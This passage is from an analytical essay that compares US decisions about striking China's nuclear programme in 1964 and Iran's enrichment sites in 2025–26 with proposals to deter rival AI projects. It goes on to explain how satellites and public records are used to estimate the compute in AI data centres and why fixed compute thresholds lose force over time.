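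In April 1964 he described Lanzhou as incomplete, unaware that it had begun producing bomb material three months earlier. Also in April, workers at another site, Jiuquan, made the first nuclear components of the bomb. By then, an attack on both plants he listed might have been too late to prevent the first test.

On 15 September 1964 Bundy, McCone, Rusk and McNamara decided that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the sites only if the United States and China were already fighting. They still wanted to ask the Soviet Union about joint action, and President Johnson approved both recommendations that day. Ten days later Bundy raised this with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States.

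On 5 October, McCone told the president that a U-2 flight could help determine the date of the test, but that the case for flying depended on how much the date mattered (*Memorandum for the Record*, 1964). By then, the date mattered mainly for public relations.

The test came two years to the day after Kennedy had learned of the missiles in Cuba. American aircraft collected debris from the explosion, and within days the Atomic Energy Commission found to its surprise that the bomb contained uranium-235. A U-2 with an infrared camera confirmed only in December that Lanzhou was running.

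### What home soil changed

An air strike on Cuba would also have hit a sovereign country, but the Soviet Union could avoid one by taking its missiles home. China's programme was already on its own soil, so it could not be withdrawn. Its plants were deep in the interior, where the United States could not pass off an attack as part of fighting near the border. Robert Johnson warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan, and that Chinese or Soviet leaders might mistake a limited raid for the start of a general attack. He also expected critics to see an attack as an American effort to keep non-white countries militarily inferior. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still argues from sovereignty, now on Iran's behalf, and in *Iranian Nuclear Issue* (2026) calls the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites a violation of the United Nations Charter.

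Khrushchev could also overrule Castro about the missiles in Cuba, but no outside power had such control over the Chinese programme. American analysts judged in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) that by mid-1960 the programme was probably advanced enough to survive a complete end to Soviet aid. Khrushchev had nothing he could withdraw to stop the programme, even if he had wanted to help Harriman.

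In 1962 Kennedy objected to where the Soviet missiles were, so the Soviet Union could satisfy him by moving them and still keep its ability to build more. He objected to China having the bomb at all, and shipping equipment away would not have removed the knowledge of how to make one.

The United States also had no good moment to act. Before the test, China had done nothing that other governments were likely to accept as grounds for an attack. After it, Robert Johnson expected them to treat China as an established nuclear power, as they did France. He considered whether treaties could provide grounds by establishing that no further country had the right to nuclear weapons. But China would probably have tested before anyone could negotiate them, and he doubted that other countries would accept them as permission for an American attack.

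He also did not favour announcing a red line, because a general threat might cover cases in which the United States would not want to follow through, and it would prompt China to put air defences around its plants. When William Bundy, by then at the State Department, suggested in September 1964 that Rusk hint publicly at preventive action, Robert Johnson opposed it for similar reasons. The clearest warning of the test, the tower at Lop Nur, appeared in photographs only about ten weeks beforehand, and the analysts who saw it disagreed about what it meant.

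### Other reasons for restraint

None of this proves that the United States held back because the programme was on Chinese soil. President Johnson may simply have thought he could live with a small Chinese arsenal. In November 1963 Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff drew on Robert Johnson's work to tell McGeorge Bundy that if China was going to be cautious, there was less reason to attack. Rusk liked the analysis and sent the president a summary.

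Bundy was less convinced. He thought a related paper "defused the issue too much", and he wrote on a memo about preventive action that he was for it. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, took this as support for a strike. Burr and Richelson think he may have meant only more study. They also found no sign that the president had read Robert Johnson's full paper on attacking the sites. Johnson's paper probably influenced the decision, but the evidence is indirect.

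Kennedy is harder to explain this way, because he did think a Chinese bomb intolerable, yet he did not attack in the ten months between Bundy's talk with McCone and his own death. His alarm led him to look for partners and plans, but it did not make the plans any better.

Dobrynin's lack of interest ruled out a joint attack. Burr and Richelson argue that it effectively settled the question of direct action, but Johnson had rejected an unprovoked American attack ten days before Bundy and Dobrynin spoke. The coming election may also have mattered, since Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace, but he kept the same policy after he won. In November 1964 McNamara thought the nuclear sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy attacks on North Vietnam. When Johnson escalated the war in 1965, he deliberately avoided anything that could bring China into it. This fear of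 a wider war is hard to separate from the argument about home soil, because attacking Chinese territory was an obvious way to start one.

In terms of the earlier decision rule, p was close to 1, since nobody doubted that China was building a bomb. The chance of stopping it was low, the expected loss was moderate on Robert Johnson's account, and the downsides of acting were large. Because these last three considerations all favoured restraint, we can't tell from this case which one was decisive.

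### If the advance were intolerable

Robert Johnson's main argument for accepting a Chinese bomb was that the United States would still be able to devastate China afterwards. Leaders who thought a rival's decisive AI intolerable could not rely on this argument, because the United States might have no such power over that rival. The argument would regain much of its force if nuclear weapons still deterred whoever held such AI, as Delaney expects for early superintelligence. How reassuring the restraint of 1964 is therefore depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence would survive decisive AI.

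His practical objections would apply no matter how large the feared loss was. An attacker might still miss some sites, and the people who knew how to rebuild would survive. An attack would also be more dangerous today because China now has nuclear weapons, which it lacked when Americans debated attacking it.

Delay, however, would be worth more in a race towards decisive AI than it was in 1964. Robert Johnson could not see what the United States would do with the four or five years that an attack might gain, after which it would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. A government in an AI race could use the time to try to reach decisive AI first. It might therefore settle for an attack that fell far short of reversing the rival's programme.

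Kennedy's conduct in 1963 is a better guide to such a government than President Johnson's in 1964. Foster recalled that Kennedy was even willing to give up a planned NATO nuclear force in return for Soviet help against China. Kennedy formed his view before anyone in his government had thoroughly studied what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson finished the first draft of such a study in June 1963, but Kennedy probably never saw it.

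## Iran's uranium enrichment: red lines and air strikes against a gradual programme

The United States let China test an atomic bomb in 1964, but in June 2025 it joined Israel in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Iran had never tested a bomb, but its programme had advanced in small steps over two decades, largely in plants that inspectors visited and that Iran described as civilian. Its opponents therefore had to decide for themselves when it had gone too far.

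### One process for fuel and bombs

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each machine changes the mixture very little, so a plant passes the gas through thousands of them. The same centrifuges can make power station fuel at 3 to 5% uranium-235, fuel for Iran's research reactor in Tehran at 20%, and bomb material at about 90%.

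Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes at the early stages. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. If none of these is lost, a plant has to remove about 844 of the other atoms to reach 4.5%, the level used at Iran's Bushehr power station, another 144 to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235, which spreads the work a little more evenly. Even so, a plant that makes power-station fuel has done about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and one that makes 60% uranium has done about 99% of it.

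### Breakout time

Governments needed some way to say how close Iran was, and they settled on breakout time. This is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to do so. Roughly,

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ work the centrifuges can do in a year.

Enriching natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units, the unit engineers use to measure enrichment. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran run 5,060 old centrifuges, each capable of about one unit a year, so Iran would have needed roughly a year to produce that much. If it had started with uranium already enriched to 60%, only about 60 units would have remained, and the same machines could have finished in less than a week.

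Breakout time made a gradual process easier to discuss. The Obama administration estimated it at two to three months before the 2015 nuclear deal and negotiated limits meant to raise it to at least a year, which it thought would leave enough time to detect a dash for a bomb and respond. But there is no physical reason to treat twelve months as safe and ten as dangerous. The figure also leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, and it doesn't show whether Iran's leaders wanted one. By 2025 American officials put breakout at a week or less, but estimated that a finished bomb would take three to six months. A politician could make Iran look much closer to a bomb or much further from one by choosing which estimate to cite.

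### Where governments drew the line

Iran's opponents drew their lines in very different places.

| Year | Who drew the line | Where it lay | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | UN Security Council | No enrichment at all | Kept enriching, under sanctions |
| 2012 | Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu | Less 20% uranium than a first bomb would need | Kept its stock of gas below that amount |
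| 2015 | Iran and six powers, in the nuclear deal | Enrichment to 3.67% and a stockpile of 300 kg | Complied until 2019, then exceeded both limits |
| 2026 | The Trump administration | No enrichment, the main plants dismantled and the highly enriched uranium removed | Refused |

Netanyahu drew the most famous red line. At the United Nations in September 2012, he held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew the line across it. He wanted to stop Iran before it finished what he called the second stage of enrichment, to about 20%, because the last stage would take only months or weeks and might be hard to detect. President Obama promised to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, which put his line considerably later in Iran's progress.

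Iran then kept making 20% uranium but turned some of it into powder for reactor fuel, so its stock of gas stayed below the amount Netanyahu had in mind. That may have been a response to his threat, though Iran also had a use for the fuel. Meanwhile it installed more centrifuges, which shortened its breakout time without crossing his line. This is an example of salami tactics, advancing in steps so small that none seems to justify a response.

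The same thing happened on a larger scale after the 2015 deal broke down. Iran enriched uranium past 3.67% in July 2019, returned to 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April, which no other country without nuclear weapons was doing. By 2022 it had more 20% uranium than Netanyahu's line would have allowed, and some at 60%, but no air strikes followed. Netanyahu was out of office for much of that time, and the Biden administration was trying to revive the deal. In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to almost 84%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations, and again no attack followed.

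### Why the attacks came when they did

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, more than four years after Iran first enriched uranium to 60%. The day before, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The finding concerned Iran's poor cooperation over undeclared material and sites, not its level of enrichment. That same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

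Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun turning it into weapons, but American intelligence agencies believed Iran had stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Netanyahu also said he had ordered the operation in November 2024. By then Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. If his account is right, the vote in June 2025 did not cause the attack. The decision rule from the first section can explain the timing without dramatic new evidence, because the chance of success, q, had risen and the cost, C, had fallen.

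The trigger for the second war is even harder to identify. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the attacks started on the 28th. Fortune (2026) noted that American leaders gave different reasons for them, including setting back the nuclear programme and pre-empting an Iranian missile attack. The day before the war, the IAEA reported that it could not give the size or location of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. That uncertainty may have been alarming in itself, but it was a less clear trigger than the photographs of 1962.

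### The reversal by agreement

The 2015 deal came close to reversing Iran's programme. In December of that year Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, stored them under IAEA seal, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. Other governments lifted sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed these steps. The inspectors stayed, and had access to both the enrichment plants and the workshops where Iran made its centrifuges. In Cuba, by contrast, the United States had to count missiles on the decks of departing ships.

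The deal's critics correctly objected that it left Iran with a working enrichment industry and let the main limits lapse after ten to fifteen years. It still took most of the dangerous material out of the country and gave other countries about a year's warning of a bomb.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the wider inspections, and the IAEA lost access to the centrifuge workshops. In June 2024 the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, was still complaining that Iran had not readmitted several inspectors it had barred (UN News, *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access*, 2024). Iran then had about 140 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and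 this stock tripled in the following year.

The removal was sound, but the bargain that gave Iran a reason not to start again failed, and the United States was the first to leave it. Iran went from its first breach to 60% enrichment in 21 months, using equipment and skills that the deal had let it keep.

### The reversal by force

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, gives the best available account of what Iran had when the bombing started. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this more enriched material, which contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg as about enough for a bomb, so Iran could have made ten bombs if it had enriched the material further.

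Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and on 22 June the United States struck the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Trump said that the programme had been "completely and fully obliterated". The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early report that the strikes had set it back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025).

Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported a more considered estimate in May 2026. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they raised this to nine to twelve months. That implies a delay of three to nine months, which may or may not meet Delaney's standard of at least six months for effective sabotage of an AI programme. Two months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate, partly because American forces concentrated on conventional targets and partly because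 they had few nuclear targets left that they could easily destroy.

The estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, so even a setback of a few months can matter. If the figure was still about a year in May 2026, Iran had not visibly made up the lost time in the eleven months since the strikes. The bombing had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said that this was why they were no longer enriching. In this respect the strikes went further than the 2015 deal, which had let enrichment continue at a low level.

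Iran may also have lost more than the estimate suggests. Israel killed several of its leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Slattery and colleagues that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the damage to Iran's air defences had made it easier to stop any future rush to build a bomb.

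The uranium enriched to 60% is the main reason to doubt that the strikes reversed Iran's programme. The IAEA believes that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, told Reuters that Iran probably still has all of it, too deep for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending soldiers to seize it. Iran has since collapsed tunnels and booby-trapped the entrances to the store, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran fortifies cache of near bomb grade enriched uranium*. That would slow Iranian engineers as well as American raiders, but it suggests that Iran thinks there is something inside worth protecting.

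The bombing also ended most of the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled them in November. In February 2026 the agency saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It asked to visit, but Iran refused. By June 2026 the IAEA could give no information on the size, composition or location of the enriched uranium. It also could not count Iran's centrifuges, which it had been unable to do since 2021.

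Before June 2025, the United States and Israel faced several working plants and a known quantity of enriched uranium. Afterwards, they faced far fewer working plants, if any, and a stockpile that nobody outside Iran could account for.

### The position in late 2026

The negotiations of 2026 have mostly been about this uranium. In April the United States asked Iran to stop enriching for at least 20 years and send all its highly enriched uranium abroad. Iran offered to dilute the uranium under supervision instead, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that set on-site dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that inspectors would struggle to verify the stock after so long a gap.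 The inspectors did not get the chance to try, because fighting resumed on 8 July and both governments declared the agreement dead.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors have visited only one Iranian site since the 2025 bombing, Bushehr, most recently in September. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme.

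The IAEA still does not know exactly where the newer Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Large-scale fighting has mostly stopped, but the American naval blockade of Iran and the disruption of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz continue. In an interview on 11 November, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled out sending "a single atom" of enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026).

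### The comparison with MAIM

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the 2025 paper that proposed MAIM. Three months after the first strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* to critics who said that MAIM lacked the features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation. They answered that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that states would disrupt a rival's project because they saw it as an imminent threat, much as the United States was pre-empting Iran's nuclear programme.

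The Iranian case does support part of this argument. Two governments attacked a programme on a rival's home soil because of what it might produce. The two writers also argue that threats can deter without a precise red line, so long as they shape the rival's sense of risk. Iran enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade but, as far as anyone has shown, did not produce weapons-grade uranium in quantity or build a bomb. Vague threats may have helped to stop it from going further, although Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, and fear of attack is only one possible reason for its restraint.

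Stopping just short of the threshold would be less reassuring with AI than with uranium. Uranium enriched to 60% needs more work before it becomes a practical weapon, but AI just short of decisive could already be very useful to an army or a spy agency.

The biggest difference is that Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer with. It still choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's oil, and set off a global energy crisis. If the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, each would have to consider nuclear war as part of C. The absence of nuclear weapons makes an attack much easier to contemplate but does not guarantee one, since China in 1964 had no bomb either and the Americans held back. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with milder sabotage and escalate gradually, which would keep C lower, but they wrote when the attack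 on Iran still looked like a twelve-day campaign. The next round killed Iran's supreme leader and became a war that remained unsettled in its ninth month. That war's aims went beyond the nuclear programme, so it is an imperfect test of their proposal, but it shows how hard it can be to keep such a campaign limited.

The IAEA could also measure Iran's progress in kilograms and percentages. AI has no equivalent of breakout time, because nobody knows how much work separates a given model from decisive AI. Analysts can count chips as they counted centrifuges, but a better training method can change how much compute an advance requires, whereas physics fixes the work needed to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too loose a term to serve as a red line, and they propose fully automated AI research as a more specific one. Iran's opponents disagreed for two decades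 about where to act, even though they had a far better measure than that.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections. Iran's history gives mixed support for this. The country accepted intrusive inspections in 2015 after years of sanctions, threats and sabotage, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged its centrifuges. After the bombing, it shut the inspectors out, and it now cites the threat of further attacks as its reason. Pressure may have helped secure inspections while Iran could still hope that accepting them would prevent an attack. Once the bombing had started, Iran could also see inspections as a way for its attackers to find targets.

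Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a rival that ignores warnings and hardens its projects against sabotage would confirm its belligerent intentions. Iran's buried uranium shows why that inference is risky, since a country would hide its material whether it planned to build a bomb or only expected to be bombed again.

Even the most successful part of the Iranian case would be hard to repeat with AI. Iran no longer had the uranium it shipped to Russia in 2015, but a state that handed over its model weights could keep a copy.

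## AI data centres: what satellites and public records reveal

A state can easily copy its model weights, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Developers keep these chips in data centres, which need as much electricity as a town and heavy cooling equipment. Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles a missile site, because they are large, stay in one place and take many months to build.

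The research group Epoch AI runs the most detailed public survey of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The cooling units are usually rectangular, with fans on top, and sit on the roof or beside the walls. Chinese substations are often inside a building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

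Public records supply much of the rest. American companies need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and size of the generators and sometimes include blueprints. Companies also disclose figures in reports and on social media. Epoch had six sources on the electrical capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW) per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

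Images can also show that a company's account is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but they still appeared unfinished in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, which had been offered permits for 15.

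### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of how much computing a building can support. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates

power for computing = capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The next step is

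number of chips = power for computing ÷ power needed per chip,

counting each chip's share of the servers and network around it. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second.

Analysts can rarely tell from an image which chips a data centre contains. Epoch usually infers this from its records of who has bought which chips, and assumes that owners install them about three months after the sale.

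The cooling estimates have been accurate where Epoch could check them. At one Google building, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied a capacity almost identical to the one in a permit document. The method is less reliable when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Epoch thinks about 80% of its estimates of computing power in megawatts are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

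### Huawei's site at Horinger

A Chinese site is the most relevant example, since an American president would be asking about one. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. The dates and figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026.

| Date | What analysts saw | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
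| October 2023 | Land clearing | None | None |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with coloured smears over the fans that showed they were turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Water vapour above Building 1, and a crane still over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, its fans turning and cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, its fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |

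Given Epoch's usual margin of error, the true figure behind its 170 MW estimate could be anywhere from about 121 to 238 MW. If Epoch is right about the chips, the site has the equivalent of 58,000 to 113,000 H100s.

The real uncertainty is larger, because other parts of the estimate do not come from the images. Epoch inferred which Ascend chip models were installed and assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district. If all the racks were in use, the estimate of compute would be about a third higher.

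Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, shows how much an estimate of computing power can depend on the chips assumed. In December 2025 a satellite photographed snow in the fan openings of some of its cooling units. Warm air would have melted the snow, so those units were probably off, and Epoch AI put the power in use at 85 MW. Epoch originally took this to mean 66,000 H100-equivalents, but its *Alibaba Zhangbei* now gives 16,000 for the same date and power. The fourfold difference must therefore come from the chips, which Epoch now believes to be Nvidia's H20.

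Buildings that look alike can also hold very different amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, every building at a site in Nebraska has about 79 MW for computing. The first, opened in 2024, holds the equivalent of 40,000 H100s. The third, from 2026, holds the equivalent of 111,000, and Epoch expects a fifth building to hold about 400,000 in 2028.

Horinger gave more warning than Cuba did. Its first building opened twenty months after the land was cleared, whereas the missile site at San Cristóbal went from nothing visible to recognisable missiles in under seven weeks. But no stage in building a data centre corresponds to a missile becoming ready to fire. Horinger grew one building at a time, and no single building was an obvious reason to act.

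### How much of China the public survey covers

On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its survey covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the survey are American. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch's data from September 2026, includes 86 sites, three of them Chinese. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns against reading it as a measure of where companies are building.

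A satellite can photograph Inner Mongolia as easily as Texas, but analysts have to know where to look. Epoch often finds sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, and many governments put far fewer permits online than American counties do. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from images alone, because the buildings may look too ordinary. China does publish some records, however, such as a local government's September 2026 notice that another building at Horinger had passed its completion checks.

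The thin coverage makes national comparisons risky. Horinger has about 5% of the compute of the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. This is much better evidence about Horinger than about China, which may have larger sites that nobody has reported publicly. American intelligence agencies presumably know more, since they have better satellites, spies and intercepted communications.

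Chip sales provide a second check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The other 3.36 million belonged to small firms and unknown owners. These records limit how much a state could be hiding, but they often identify the owner without showing where the chips are.

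### Hiding a site or dividing it

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if its owner doesn't try to hide it. Smaller sites are harder to identify because their cooling equipment is much like that of a hospital or hotel. They cannot rule out that a state trying to hide its chips could have secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Horinger, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, falls within that range. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study that used public images, so an intelligence agency might be able to detect smaller sites.

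In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed a less likely place to hide a data centre than an underground site or a building disguised as ordinary industry, mainly because hardware needs frequent repairs by hand during large training runs.

A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres and at most five days to a hundred-day run. Splitting the run would hide little, because even the smallest site would use 300 MW, nearly twice as much as Horinger. But it would make the run's total size harder to judge, since an analyst would have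 to work out which sites were connected. An attacker would also face 23 targets instead of one.

Much smaller sites are a more serious problem for verification, which means checking that a rival is keeping its promises. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a developer could exceed several legal and proposed limits on training by using many small sites, though training becomes much less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that training over the internet is growing about twentyfold a year, but doubts that the developers who use it will gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep improving.

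For now, a state racing to build the world's most capable model has good reason to use large sites, and others can probably find most of them. But a state that only wants to break a strict limit on training can hide more easily.

### What happens inside

Turning fans show that chips are producing heat, but chips produce heat whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch notes that companies may use these data centres to experiment, to train models or to serve users. It can even be hard to tell which company is using a data centre, because AI companies often rent compute under secret arrangements. Epoch can only speculate, for example, that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site.

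Reporters who learn what a data centre is for usually learn it from human sources. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, and that it intends to use them to serve users and has no current plans to train models on them. DeepSeek could later decide to train models there without changing anything visible in satellite images.

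The distinction between training and serving is also becoming less useful. Much of training now consists of having a model generate text or attempt problems and then learn from the results. Generating those attempts uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does. If AI systems start doing AI research, they will also use chips in this way, so a data centre that trains nothing could still help its owner pull ahead.

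No external feature of a data centre shows how good a model trained there is. Two companies could use the same chips for the same number of weeks and get very different results because one had better data or a better method. Analysts can estimate the resources used, but they have to learn about a model's quality from tests, leaks or its release.

### How a compute threshold ages

Lawmakers have tried to avoid the problem of judging quality by regulating the amount of compute used in training. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations. Rahman notes that the European Union's rules for the largest models start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and California's at 10<sup>26</sup>. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals that would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

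Satellite estimates can help enforce such a limit by indicating which sites could exceed it, but they cannot show whether a site has done so. At full speed, Horinger's chips could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Training runs fall well short of full speed, and Epoch assumed 30% of it for its 10-gigawatt plan. At that rate, and if all the chips could work together, Horinger would reach California's 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 24 days, or 17 to 34 days given the estimate's margin of 1.4. An analyst could therefore be fairly confident that the site was able to cross the line within five weeks.

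A fixed limit also loses its meaning as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by g every year. If a model of that level takes T operations today, then after t years it will take

T ÷ g<sup>t</sup>.

This example assumes that g is 3, though its true value is uncertain. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in four. By then, a developer could build a model as dangerous as the ones the law was written for with little more than 1% of the permitted compute. If g were 2, reaching that point would take a little over six years. The thousandfold difference between the strictest and loosest treaty proposals equals about six years of progress if g is 3 and ten if g is 2.

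Chips are also improving, which reduces the power a project needs and makes it harder to detect by satellite. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and that chip performance per watt rises by about 1.6 times a year. If better methods also cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year (g = 3), the electricity needed to train a given model in a given time would fall by a factor of 4.8 every year. A project that needs a 130 MW site today would then fit into 10 MW, the size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable, in about 20 months. With better chips alone, this would take about five and a half years.

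Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch more companies and smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of enforcement. Inspectors can still monitor chips at declared sites when the limit falls, and new chips come from only a few factories.

This decay is worse for a ban than for a warning system. A ban has to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Decisive AI depends on a lead over rivals, and the state with the most compute can usually adopt better methods too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the leaders are still building larger sites. Comparing sites fails if one side keeps an important method secret. A developer whose method was ten times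 as efficient could match a rival with ten times the compute while looking far behind in satellite pictures.

### The "dead zone" and the proposed cartel

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the editors' summary, Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are deeply integrated and often work in exactly the same way. Nuclear technology, by contrast, occupies a narrow part of the economy and has facilities that outsiders can observe.

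AI arms control is so hard because military AI looks like civilian AI and AI is also spread widely through the economy. If military AI looked different, inspectors could check for it without learning much else. If AI were confined to a few laboratories, a state could let inspectors examine those thoroughly and keep the rest of its economy private. As it is, inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets to learn anything useful, and a state might fear that access more than cheating by its rival.

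Outsiders can estimate the size of a large data centre without entering it, so verifying an agreement that limited only the size or number of such sites might require fairly little intrusion. An agreement about what the chips are doing would be much harder to verify. Inspectors could grade Iran's dual-use uranium by its enrichment, but no similar measurement separates a civilian AI model from a military one.

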